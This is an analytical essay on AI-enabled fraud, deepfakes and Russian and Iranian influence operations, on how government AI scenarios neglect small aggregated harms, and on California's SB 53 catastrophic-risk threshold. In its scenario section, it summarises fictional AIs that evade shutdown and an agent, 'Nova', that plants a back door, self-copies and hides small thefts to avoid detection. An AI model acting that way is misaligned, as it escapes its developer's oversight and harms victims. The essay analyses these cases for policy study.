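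The fall in trust came from an honest demonstration of what AI can do, not from a disinformation campaign or an attempt to deceive the visitors about a political event. If reminders like this lower trust, surveys may partly measure how much people have heard about deepfakes rather than how many they have seen.

### General distrust and better judgement

A reader who trusts news less may have become suspicious of everything, or better at telling true stories from false ones. *Echoes of Doubt*, a study of whether lessons about generative AI help people judge news, calls the latter skill "truth discrimination". Suppose, for illustration, that a person judges 50 true stories and 50 false ones.

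| | True stories believed | False stories believed | Total believed | Judged correctly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At first | 45 | 30 | 75 | 65 |
| After general distrust | 35 | 20 | 55 | 65 |
| After better discrimination | 45 | 10 | 55 | 85 |

In both cases the person goes from believing 75 stories to believing 55, so a survey that measured only how much of the news people believe would find the same fall in trust. But the person who got better at telling true stories from false ones stops believing 20 false stories and no true ones, while the person who became more distrustful of all news stops believing one true story for every false one.

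General distrust does much more harm when fakes are rare. Suppose a person sees 950 true stories and 50 false ones, and becomes 20 percentage points less likely to believe any story, as in the second row. They would believe 10 fewer false stories but also 190 fewer true ones. Even a health agency that publishes only accurate warnings would be believed 20 percentage points less often, with very little benefit to its audience.

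Most trust surveys ask people how much they trust the media or the government in general, so they can't separate trust in true stories from trust in false ones. A better test, repeated every year, would show people a mix of true and false stories and record the answers for each kind separately.

### The Russian and Iranian campaigns

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two propaganda campaigns whose operators used ChatGPT. A Russian campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and an Iranian one was about the war between the United States and Iran.

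The Russian campaign had some success. During protests in Bolivia in May, its operators released a fake recording of a state water company employee claiming that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water to La Paz. The Bolivian government issued a denial, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. In Ecuador, a news organisation investigated a false video claiming that the government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine.

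The operators also tricked people into doing some of their work. They posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. According to the operators, some schools held the events and sent photographs. Stories about the events then appeared in Peruvian and Polish media, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*).

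The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Few readers commented on the articles or reacted to them on social media. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). But one outlet that carried the articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, so more people may have read them than reacted.

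OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian one 4 on a six-point impact scale. Most of the campaigns it tracks score 1 or 2. In August 2026, for example, the company exposed Russian accounts that promoted a fake think tank in Israel. Constantinescu (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation*, reports that 34 of the 36 think-tank articles OpenAI checked were copies of other people's work, and that the campaign reached few people.

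In these cases, placing stories in established outlets worked better than using fake accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Social media comments, which AI makes very easy to produce, did worst. These results don't support the fear that mass access lets anyone with a chatbot sway the public by producing enough material. The Russian operators had a staff, which an amateur with a free ChatGPT account does not. They ran what looked like a real research centre and paid salaries to researchers in Latin America who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Most of the centre's output was those researchers' own work.

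An official denial is also a limited measure of harm. It shows that officials thought a claim had spread far enough to need an answer, but not that most people believed it or that anyone trusted the government less afterwards. In La Paz, a false rumour about water supplies could cause trouble within hours by making people hoard water, and the denial may have ended the matter. The operators' own reports are even less reliable because, as Lautman notes, the operators exaggerated their successes to their superiors and took credit for events they hadn't caused.

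OpenAI can detect only people who use its products, so these ratings don't cover operators who run a downloaded model on their own computers. Those operators may be more or less skilled than the Russian group.

### What trust surveys can show

Trust in the news was low in some countries before most people had access to capable AI, and Vaccari and Chadwick noted in 2020 that it was falling around the world. Schiff and colleagues ran experiments on samples that matched American adults on characteristics such as age, gender and race. Some participants saw a scandal but no claim that it was fake. In early 2021, 28 percent of that group in one experiment and 33 percent in another said they trusted the media. In two experiments in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, 23 percent did.

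Chatbots can't explain those figures, because hardly anyone was using them yet. The figures also don't measure a decline precisely, since the two samples from early 2021, collected within a few months of each other, differ by five points. A later national survey that found trust at 20 percent would therefore be very weak evidence about AI's effect. Political polarisation, scandals and mistakes by journalists could all lower trust during the same years, and a drop caused by fakes would look the same in the totals.

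To measure how fakes affect public trust, researchers would need to survey people who saw many fakes and similar people who saw few, both before and after they saw them. If trust fell equally in both groups, fakes probably weren't the main cause. Even this comparison could miss an effect that reaches everyone. For example, news coverage could convince people who have never seen a deepfake that deepfakes are everywhere.

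### Do fraud victims stop trusting banks?

Far more people lose money to fraud than encounter a Russian propagandist, so fraud might do more damage to trust. A woman who sends money to a caller imitating her son with a cloned voice may stop answering the phone, or blame the bank for allowing the payment and the police for never calling back. The FBI's and UNODC's figures don't show how often this happens, because they count complaints and money.

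A single survey of fraud victims could easily mislead, since trusting people may be easier to defraud. Suppose 70 percent of future victims trust strangers before the fraud and 55 percent do afterwards, while the figure for everyone else stays at 50 percent. A survey taken after the fraud would find victims more trusting than other people, even though the fraud had reduced the share of them who trust strangers by 15 percentage points. Surveys of trust in banks could mislead in the opposite direction if customers of badly run banks are both more distrustful and more likely to be defrauded. Victims would then report low trust even if the fraud hadn't changed it. Researchers would have to survey the same people before and after, with a large enough group that some are defrauded in between.

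They would also need to ask about trust in each institution separately. A victim whose bank refunds the money within a week might trust the bank more and the phone company less. Rules like Singapore's, which make banks and phone companies compensate some victims, could therefore protect trust as well as savings.

Distrust does the most damage when people have nothing better to turn to. A German who doubts what he sees on social media can subscribe to the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. In the early 1990s, Albanians distrusted their slow state banks but had no sound alternative, and many lent their savings to pyramid schemes.

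### The case for doubting the danger

Sceptics first question how far misinformation reaches. According to research cited in *Echoes of Doubt*, people come across it less often than most of us assume, even though public concern about it is fairly high. Those who do read a lot of it often have strong political views already, so it may change few minds. A false story also competes with everything else a person reads and hears. Schiff and colleagues compare this argument to the finding that political campaigns have minimal effects on voters.

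The results on deepfakes mostly agree. The fake Obama clips left people unsure more often than they deceived them, and the Iranian operators' AI-written comments got little response. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* summarises an earlier OpenAI report, which similarly concluded that a campaign's impact depended more on the reach and coordination of its accounts than on AI-generated content alone. Publishing a hundred times as many posts may therefore add little influence if nobody follows the accounts.

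This is a good argument against the claim that fakes easily persuade people. It is weaker against the liar's dividend, since a politician can call a true story fake without spreading any fakes. It also provides little evidence about effects over several years. The experiments measured reactions to one video, one statement or one short quiz, and although the German researchers followed their readers for five months, they didn't keep exposing them to fakes.

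The experiments also took place in Britain, the United States and Germany, where people can check a suspicious video against many other sources. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* notes that few researchers have studied fragile states, where people trust institutions less and have less control over what information reaches them. In Sudan, someone who doubts a recording of a military commander may have no independent newspaper to consult, and may have to decide that day whether to leave home.

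## Which harms published AI scenarios include

Fraud, overloaded courts and doubts about genuine recordings already exist. Officials who test a policy against scenarios will prepare for a large increase in these harms only if the scenarios include it. Scenario writers may prefer disasters, which make better stories, and systematically neglect large numbers of small harms.

Three published sets, with 15 scenarios in total, offer some evidence of which harms AI scenarios include. The oldest is *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which the UK Government Office for Science developed in 2023 and replaced with a new set in June 2026. The third is the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, which has five scenarios, each with two alternative endings.

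### A rule for 15 scenarios

For every scenario in the table below, a harm counts as driving the plot if a main turning point or the ending would be different without it. A harm counts as only mentioned if the story includes it but would unfold in much the same way without it.

Aggregate misuse counts only if people cause the harm deliberately, in many separate acts. A single catastrophe counts whether it comes from an attacker, a war or an AI that has escaped human control. A catastrophe that people fear can also drive the plot, even if it hasn't happened by the end. If a harm plays different roles in a scenario's two endings, the table gives the larger one. The table covers only the stories, not the annexes or policy advice published with them.

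| Scenario | Aggregate misuse | Single catastrophe | Names fraud or scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK, 2023** | | | |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Mentioned | Mentioned | No |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Absent | Absent | No |
| AI "Wild West" | Drives the plot | Absent | Yes |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Absent | Drives the plot (feared) | No |
| AI Disappoints | Mentioned | Absent | No |
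| **UK, 2026** | | | |
| Slow Burn | Mentioned | Absent | No |
| Open Frontier | Drives the plot | Mentioned | No |
| Augmented Growth | Mentioned | Mentioned | No |
| Transformation Economy | Mentioned | Mentioned | No |
| Take-Off | Absent | Drives the plot (feared) | No |
| **Centre for Future Generations** | | | |
| Plateau | Drives the plot | Mentioned | Yes |
| Big AI | Drives the plot | Absent | No |
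| Diplomacy | Absent | Drives the plot (feared) | Yes, by an AI |
| Arms Race | Absent | Drives the plot | No |
| Take-off | Mentioned | Drives the plot (feared) | Yes |

Aggregate misuse drives the plot of four scenarios and appears in six others, while a single catastrophe drives five and appears in five others. The split is nearly even, so these sets of scenarios don't support the simplest version of the claim that aggregate misuse is systematically neglected. In the ten British scenarios, disinformation and frequent cyberattacks occur by 2030, but no catastrophe does.

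Only four of the 15 scenarios name fraud or scams, and fraud by human criminals matters to the plot of just one, "Wild West". The writers mostly place small harms and catastrophes in different futures, and no scenario has a plot driven by both. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires both, because small harms first weaken a society and a shock then breaks it.

The sample is small and not random. The same office wrote two of the three sets, and the second of those is a revision of the first. A sample with more stories about war or superintelligence would probably contain more catastrophes.

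Some of the entries are debatable. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", attacks on infrastructure and public services become more frequent and severe. Another reader might say misuse drives that plot, though many of these attacks seem too large to count as small harms. In "Big AI", a wave of deepfakes, some targeting the US president, helps persuade the government to restrict open-weight models. But AI companies were lobbying for the same restrictions, so the government might have imposed them without the deepfakes. Changing both entries would leave the total at four.

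### Where misuse went in the British method

The Government Office for Science began its 2023 scenarios with a list of 27 uncertainties, one of which was the level of misuse. It grouped these into five broad uncertainties, then narrowed their 32 combinations to 13 and finally to five. More than 70 experts contributed to the project, which the office completed quickly to inform the AI Safety Summit of November 2023.

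The group called "level and distribution of use" included the level of misuse, along with business adoption and public opinion. Its two extremes describe how widely people use AI and how they feel about it, but don't mention misuse. The 32 combinations therefore didn't specify how much criminals used AI, and the writers had to decide that later, when they turned the five chosen combinations into stories.

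Some items had to be grouped together. Making misuse a separate uncertainty would have doubled the number of combinations to 64, and there were similar reasons to separate every other item on the list. Misuse also depends partly on the other uncertainties, since criminals can do more with AI when anyone can download it.

The office also set aside several trends that it considered fairly certain. One was that AI would go on worsening existing harms such as disinformation and deception. It expected readers to assume that these trends were present to some extent in all five scenarios, even where a story didn't mention them. So it gave these harms less space partly because it was confident they would grow. A careful reader would add them to every scenario, but an official who fills in a stress-testing grid from the one-paragraph summaries probably wouldn't.

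### A future full of petty crime

"AI 'Wild West'" covers aggregate misuse more fully than any other scenario in the three sets. In it, many companies and countries offer moderately capable AI. In 2025, phishing and identity-theft add-ons for open-source models appear on the dark web. New social and shopping platforms open before their owners know how to moderate them, which makes them easy for scammers to exploit. By 2030, criminals can accurately clone people's voices and other biometric data, and many people have fallen victim to organised crime. Foreign states steal trade secrets from British businesses on a large scale.

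The story includes two of the three ways in which small harms can add up. In the first, losses from fraud are large enough to slow economic growth. In the second, the authorities struggle with the number and variety of offences, and the office asks whether they might need AI to enforce the law. The story also hints at the third way, in which small harms leave a society less able to cope with a later shock. Governments are so busy with the immediate crisis that they find it hard to agree on a long-term solution, but the story includes no later shock that would show whether this matters.

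In this scenario, society doesn't collapse, new businesses flourish, and AI makes many workers more productive. The largest AI companies have fairly effective safeguards, but criminals can use other companies' models. The scenario plausibly depicts a rich country that handles fraud badly but stays rich.

The office also commissioned workshops in which 32 members of the public discussed the five scenarios. Their main worries included more crime, more sophisticated crime, unemployment, and the loss of skills and social connections, none of which requires a catastrophe. The group was too small to represent the country, and the scenarios emphasised risks.

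### How fraud disappeared in 2026

The Government Office for Science identifies "Open Frontier" as the closest equivalent to "Wild West" in the June 2026 set. On a five-point scale, both score 5 for access to AI, 2 for safety or security, 3 for use and 2 for global cooperation. Of the factors scored in both sets, only capability changed, falling from 3 to 1 because AI progress in the newer scenario slows after 2028.

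The harms are quite different, however. In "Open Frontier", AI can run cyberattacks that last for weeks, and states and criminal groups attack frequently. Attackers generally stay ahead of defenders, and some attacks disrupt critical infrastructure. Occasionally people lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources, evade shutdown and cause service outages. The scenario doesn't include voice-cloning scams or identity theft. Two scenarios with nearly the same scores can therefore lead planners to prepare for different crimes.

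An annex that compares the old and new sets explains two changes to this scenario. The office lowered the capability score and added more about the opportunities that open models create. The annex doesn't explain why fraud disappeared from the scenario.

The office knew about fraud. Another annex, on the evidence behind the scenarios, lists it among the malicious uses of AI and cites two cases that Anthropic reported in 2025. In one, AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of a Chinese espionage campaign. In the other, North Koreans used AI to get jobs at large American companies under false pretences. The Home Office, which deals with fraud, and the Ministry of Justice, which deals with the courts, took part in the scenario workshops.

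The office also warns that each story covers only the most pressing issues in that future, and that other problems may affect all five. Giving cyberattacks more space was reasonable too, because AI had become much better at hacking since 2023. But the new method should have made misuse more visible, because unlike the 2023 version, it explicitly includes malicious use in one of its scales. The worst outcome on that scale is that misuse and malfunctions are both "severe and widespread". Because the scale covers both criminals and disobedient AI systems, a writer can justify a low score with either, and much of "Open Frontier" is about the AI systems.

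### Harms with no consequences

"Slow Burn" includes a decline in trust in democratic processes, which could in principle weaken a society over many years. Fake media routinely creates false accounts of major events, and hostile states use AI agents to talk to voters online before elections. Yet the scenario scores 4 out of 5 for security, and according to its summary, security measures contain most harms effectively. The loss of trust doesn't affect anything else in the story. For example, no health agency finds that people ignore its warnings.

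The experiments on fake media were too short to show what years of exposure would do, so any long-term effects in a scenario would have been speculative. But scenarios are partly meant for exploring possibilities that nobody can yet measure.

In "Transformation Economy", AI gives everyone expert help with tasks such as legal drafting and financial modelling, and this "reduction in friction overwhelms institutions". The story doesn't specify which institutions, or what happens to people who need them. The quoted phrase is a fair description of the danger facing American courts, where AI has probably helped many people to sue without a lawyer. As in the courts, most of the extra work in the story could come from honest people, so the overload isn't necessarily a result of misuse.

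The office acknowledges that its six uncertainties "do not explicitly focus on societal impacts that could arise from AI use". The stories cover some of these impacts when they discuss adoption and jobs. The office suggests that policymakers explore others, such as loneliness, inequality and job quality, but it doesn't suggest crime. In its list of limitations, it discusses public trust as something that may determine how widely people adopt AI, not as trust in courts or banks.

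Organisations that adapt published scenarios can narrow the selection further. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios to test its own plans and chose "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off" because all three assume advanced AI. It left out "Open Frontier", the only scenario in the set where widespread misuse drives the plot. The department also redefined the uncertainty about security as whether rules can manage risk without making the country less competitive.

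That was a reasonable choice for studying how advanced AI might change medical work. But a health service also pays suppliers, issues prescriptions and holds private records, so fraud and hacking could do it a lot of harm. This is only one department, but if others choose in the same way, a set of scenarios that includes aggregate misuse could still leave most planners unprepared for it.

### Mayhem, and a theft of $140,000

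Among the Centre for Future Generations scenarios, aggregate misuse has its largest role in "Decentralised mayhem", one of the endings of "Plateau". A fictional American company releases a powerful open-weight model with safeguards meant to survive tampering. In December 2027, a research group finds a way to remove them without making the model less capable. Hackers use the altered versions to automate their attacks. The attacks aren't especially sophisticated, but there are so many that small companies, shops and local governments can't cope with the ransomware. Disinformation spreads at the same time, and people lose trust in online news.

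This story comes closest to Kasirzadeh's mechanism. Months of cybercrime worsen relations between the major powers, which often ignore attacks on their rivals. Then hackers compromise thousands of American servers. The authorities shut down the infected systems, which itself does billions of dollars of damage, and the tensions turn into conflict. The same breach might have led to less conflict a year earlier, when relations were better.

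But society repairs the damage instead of collapsing. NATO expands its cyber defence centre, the EU creates a cyber police force, and the United States, the EU and China ban the release of large open-weight models. By 2029 people are used to being constantly on guard. Small businesses pay AI companies to protect them from attacks, and one of those companies had helped make the attacks possible.

In the other ending, "A bright winter", cybercrime also rises, but large businesses and essential services have good defences. The endings diverge when a leading company carries out an enormous training run, which produces a disappointing model in one and a breakthrough in the other. The main difference between them is therefore how capable AI becomes. It would have been more useful to a government to keep the technology the same in both endings and vary the number of police investigators or how quickly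 small businesses installed updates, because a government can hire investigators but can't decide whether a training run succeeds.

"Diplomacy" describes a series of very small thefts by an AI agent called Nova. A user tells Nova to make quick profits by trading cryptocurrency. Nova uses a back door it had earlier inserted into its developer's systems, copies itself to rented servers and starts stealing. The copies send personalised scam messages and keep each cryptocurrency theft small to avoid detection. They collect about $140,000 before the developer and the US military shut them down. The user asked for profits, not theft, so this isn't misuse as Anderljung and Hazell define it.

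In the story, after an AI steals a total of $140,000, senior people resign, the president asks American companies to pause new releases, and world leaders hold an emergency summit. In reality, Americans report losing that much to internet crime in less than four minutes. The same amount stolen by a hundred unconnected fraudsters would not have led to a summit. The thefts alarm people in the story because the AI committed them on its own initiative and might do something much worse next time.

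Fear of a catastrophe causes the next turning point. Another company announces that a single user who got past its safeguards could help terrorists make a biological weapon, and the United States and China respond by restricting the public release of more capable models. The company's filters catch 95 percent of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed with a probability of 64 percent, by the same formula that applies to Bostrom's lone attackers.

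### The forecast that put digital crime first

Before the British government published any of these scenarios, its 18-month assessment from 2023, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, concluded that digital risks were the most likely to occur and would have the greatest impact. It listed cyberattacks, fraud, scams, impersonation and images of child sexual abuse, and ranked these above physical attacks and, at first, above threats to democracy. This is strong evidence that government planners working on AI risks weren't thinking only about catastrophe.

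The ranking has held up fairly well, and nothing on the public record contradicts it. Victims in the United States alone reported losing $893 million to AI-related crime in 2025, while the International AI Safety Report, published early in 2026, described no biological attack carried out with AI. Secret or undetected incidents could change the comparison.

The UK government also made some more specific predictions, with words that correspond to ranges of probability:

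- It thought criminals' use of AI was "highly likely" (80 to 90 percent) to make scams, fraud and several other crimes more frequent and more sophisticated. Voice cloning has clearly made some scams more sophisticated. Reported losses have also risen, but nobody knows how much of the rise is due to AI.
- It considered it "unlikely" (25 to 35 percent) that AI would fully automate hacking by 2025. This was right, though the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported came fairly close. In April 2026 an AI model completed a simulated attack on a small company's network without help.
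- It thought open-source models were "highly unlikely" (10 to 20 percent) to overtake the best commercial ones by 2025. They didn't, although the Government Office for Science puts their lag at only about three months.

A few correct predictions don't show whether the stated probabilities were accurate, since an event with a 30 percent chance usually doesn't happen. The claim about the greatest impact is also hard to test, because the government didn't specify how to compare stolen money with lost trust.

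Even this assessment has little detail about fraud. The summary mentions it, but the longer list of the six most significant risks has no separate entry for it and includes phishing only as a method of cyberattack. The list also omits the risk that courts or colleges will receive more submissions than they can process, though the government did expect that there would be risks it hadn't foreseen.

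A ranking of harms that was accurate for 2025 may not hold for 2030. AI has become much more capable, and the balance between ordinary crime and catastrophe may shift. Scenario writers could therefore accept everything in the 2023 assessment and still have good reason to concentrate on larger dangers that might come later.

### Why small harms drop out of the story

Stories need turning points, and harm that builds up from many small misuses of AI provides few. A benefits office whose backlog grows by 20 applications a day is in trouble after a year, but no single day marks the change. "Decentralised mayhem" creates a turning point by having everything start when someone removes one model's safeguards. In "Augmented Growth", governments cooperate because of unspecified "dangerous real-world AI incidents". Real fraud has grown without such a moment. American fraud losses were already rising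 steeply before ChatGPT existed, and criminals adopted chatbots gradually.

Writers can overcome this difficulty, as "Wild West" shows. Each of the 2023 scenarios lists turning points in 2025, and the ones for "Wild West" are ordinary product launches. But explaining why a new shopping platform matters takes more effort than explaining why a biological weapon does.

The choice of uncertainties also affects which harms scenarios include. The Centre for Future Generations distinguishes its scenarios mainly by whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one developer dominates or several compete. Both affect misuse, but neither measures how much harm a society suffers or how well it copes, so scenarios built this way will differ most in what AI can do and who controls it.

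The British rule against including new UK government action may be another cause. Whether small harms accumulate depends on how fast institutions recover, and much of that recovery comes from government. For example, Singapore's scam losses fell after it made banks and phone companies compensate some victims. A writer who must omit such responses can either let fraud grow beyond what any real government would allow or keep it in the background.

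Officials using a scenario can add the response themselves, but they need to know what they are responding to. A benefits office can't tell from a description such as "widespread malicious use" whether to expect 10 false claims a day or 1,000. Even an invented number would let the office calculate how many staff it would need and how long clearing the backlog would take.

The choice of experts may also have affected which harms were included. The 2026 report names 16 outside experts who advised on it or reviewed it, mainly from universities, think tanks and technology companies. None is listed as working for a bank, a police force or a fraud-prevention organisation. Someone who deals with scam victims every day might have asked why scams were left out. This is a guess, though, since the office consulted other people too, and the Home Office could have asked the same question.

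### Do people overlook gradual harm?

A more general explanation comes from Li, Jiang and Liu, who argue that people overlook gradual harms more easily than vivid disasters. They call this trajectory neglect, and it could explain why a writer would think of a blackout but not of a gradual harm such as a backlog.

But their argument mainly concerns the effects of using chatbots, and the scenarios cover those effects quite well. In "Slow Burn", many young people depend on AI companions for friendship and romance and lose the motivation to form human relationships. "Take-Off" has a similar passage. In "Big AI", psychologists report growing numbers of people who are attached to an AI and withdraw from others. The AI companions in "Plateau" are addictive. At least four of the ten scenarios in the two later sets include emotional dependence on AI, which is as gradual as any harm from fraud.

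The scenarios include emotional dependence on chatbots, which is a slow harm, so writers don't seem to overlook slow harms in general. A better explanation may be that they notice the slow effects of a new product more easily than the growth of a familiar problem. Emotional dependence on chatbots is new and obviously about AI, while fraud is an old crime that AI makes cheaper. With so few scenarios, though, the difference in coverage could be chance. Trajectory neglect might also still explain why governments and the public respond slowly to fraud, but a study of scenarios can't test that.

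### Should scenarios repeat what planners already know?

Scenario writers can reply that their job is to stretch planners' thinking. This was one of the Government Office for Science's principles for its 2023 scenarios, which were meant to depart from what policymakers regard as business as usual and, in some cases, to be uncomfortable to read. British officials already know that fraud makes up a large share of crime. They would learn nothing new from a scenario in which fraud continues at the same rate, and including it would leave less space for dangers they might not have considered.

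This is a good reason to leave out fraud at its present level, but a weak reason to leave out a tenfold increase. The benefits office described earlier could just about cope with 10 fakes a day. With 100, its backlog would grow by 90 a day and reach 4,500 after 50 working days. Few benefits departments have a plan for that, so a scenario about it would stretch their thinking at least as much as one about superintelligence, and they could do more about the backlog.

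The defence also doesn't explain why the two kinds of harm appear in separate scenarios. Officials can combine them without waiting for a new set, because the Government Office for Science encourages them to add unexpected shocks to its scenarios, such as a failed policy, a trend that stops or a surprising event. An official could start with "Slow Burn", in which fake media has worn down trust for years, and add a two-day blackout in one region. They could then ask whether people there would still believe the emergency instructions, and what the government could do beforehand to make that more likely.

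## What counts as a catastrophe: a California law and a survey of 272 experts

Legislators who regulate catastrophic risk have to decide how much harm counts as a catastrophe, and so do researchers who ask experts how likely one is. If their definition covers only losses from a single event, a million small frauds won't count, however much they cost in total.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

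California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and imposes extra duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces the text.

The larger developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. Most of these duties depend on what "catastrophic risk" means. A foreseeable and material risk qualifies only if it meets four conditions:

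- The developer's model would materially contribute to the harm.
- The harm would be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.
- The harm would arise "from a single incident".
- In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or commit a cyberattack or certain crimes with no meaningful human oversight.

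The crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft, "including theft by false pretense", which means getting someone's property by lying. So the act covers fraud, but only when an AI system commits it without meaningful supervision.

### When are 100,000 thefts one incident?

Suppose criminals use AI to steal $20,000 from each of 100,000 people. The total is $2 billion, twice the threshold. Whether the act covers these thefts depends on how they happen.

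| How the thefts happen | Is the conduct on the list? | Is it a single incident? |
|---|---|---|
| One unsupervised AI system deceives all the victims | Yes | Arguable |
| 1,000 unrelated people each start an unsupervised system that deceives 100 victims | Yes | Probably not |
| One gang deceives all the victims with a chatbot's help and supervises every conversation | No | Arguable, but it makes no difference |
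| 100,000 unrelated people each deceive one victim with a chatbot's help | No | No |

The victims lose the same amount in all four cases, but only the first has a good chance of meeting the definition. Even that is uncertain, because the act doesn't define "single incident". A developer could argue that 100,000 people heard different lies on different days, so there were 100,000 incidents. The state could reply that the thefts were a single incident because one system carried out one plan. The state's argument would be stronger if the thefts took a weekend rather than three years.

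In the second case, each person's system steals only $2 million. But if all 1,000 people had used the same trick to get around the model's safeguards, the losses would be correlated because they all came from one flaw, and a court might treat the exploitation of that flaw as a single incident.

The condition about human oversight can exclude even an enormous theft. The hackers who robbed Binance in October 2026 took $6.3 billion in a few hours, more than six times the threshold. The same theft by an AI system acting alone would meet the definition, but people planned this one for months and carried it out, so it probably wouldn't have qualified, however much AI helped them.

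Some harms can't qualify as a catastrophe under the act at any scale. The act defines property as "tangible or intangible", which should include money in a bank account. The definition doesn't cover a student's place in a class, the months a plaintiff waits for a hearing, or the public's trust in genuine recordings.

### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm didn't have to come from a single incident, so the state could more easily have added together thefts by many unsupervised copies of one model. But like California's law, the bill covered crimes by an AI system only if the system acted without meaningful human intervention, so thefts by people who used a chatbot for help would still not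 have counted. The governor signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses the term "systemic risk" without setting a threshold in deaths or dollars. The Act defines it as a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the number of people the models reach or from harm to things such as public health, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole".

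A flood of small frauds fits that wording much better than it fits California's, though the difference may be smaller in practice. The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice names four systemic risks that developers should always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Mass fraud isn't listed separately, though it might count as manipulation.

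### The case for a narrow rule

A developer can test before release whether a model gives expert-level help with a pathogen, but not whether millions of customers will add a billion dollars to the country's fraud losses over the following year. A duty to prevent the first kind of harm is therefore much clearer than a duty to prevent the second.

Scattered harm is also hard to attribute. A bank sees a transfer and a victim sees messages, but they may not know whether a model wrote the messages, or which one. If a state made developers responsible for such losses, it would have to guess each developer's share.

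Total losses would also make a poor threshold. Americans reported $893 million in losses to AI-related crime in 2025, and many victims never report. A law that added up all such losses would soon classify every popular model as a catastrophic risk. The label would then no longer distinguish a model that could help someone make a biological weapon from one that writes convincing emails.

Fraud is already a crime, with or without AI, so leaving it out of SB 53 doesn't make it legal. The legislature said it wanted a targeted law that would alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies. It also acknowledged that less advanced models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

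### What each company's framework leaves out

These are good reasons not to make one developer answer for all fraud, but they still leave nobody responsible for assessing the total. Suppose ten companies' models each add $300 million a year to fraud losses. Even without the single-incident rule, each company could truthfully report that its model adds well under $1 billion, although together they add $3 billion. A fraudster may also use one company's model to write messages, another's to clone a voice and a third's to translate. Vredenburgh's imaginary regulator, who approves risky products one at a time, has the same problem.

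A company that tried to reduce fraud might achieve little, because the fraudsters could move to a competitor. SB 53 prevents developers from using one version of this argument. A developer may disregard the risk from information that is already public, but only if people can get it from a source "other than a foundation model", so it can't defend a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. The law has no similar rule for fraud, since most fraud falls outside its definition of catastrophic risk.

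From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of critical safety incidents. If Californians lost a billion dollars to many small AI-assisted frauds, the summary might not include those losses. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It doesn't have to do the same for "catastrophic risk", so nobody has to check whether the single-incident rule leaves out too much.

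California could keep the narrow duty and collect the totals separately. For example, it could have banks record when a fraud appears to involve AI and developers report how many accounts they close for fraud. Neither figure would measure AI's effect precisely, but a rise in both would be a reason to investigate.

### How the experts judged 24 risks

A survey can count harm in ways that a law can't, because it doesn't have to assign blame. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, including fraud, cyberattacks, unemployment and environmental damage. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts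 completed all three.

The experts considered two scenarios. In "Business as Usual", governments and organisations take no additional measures against AI risks. In "Pragmatic Mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. For each risk in each scenario, the experts each divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, two of which appear here.

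| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Their average estimate for "weapons and cyberattacks" was 21.0 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 15.1 to 27.5 percent. Assuming pragmatic mitigations, the estimate was 12 percent.

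"Fraud and scams" ranked lower, outside the five most severe risks under business as usual. Even with mitigations, the experts still gave it a 5 to 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. University of Queensland (2026), whose researchers helped run the study, reports that the experts also expected fraud, misinformation and overreliance on AI to change business and society even if no catastrophe occurred.

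### Five years of losses, or one event?

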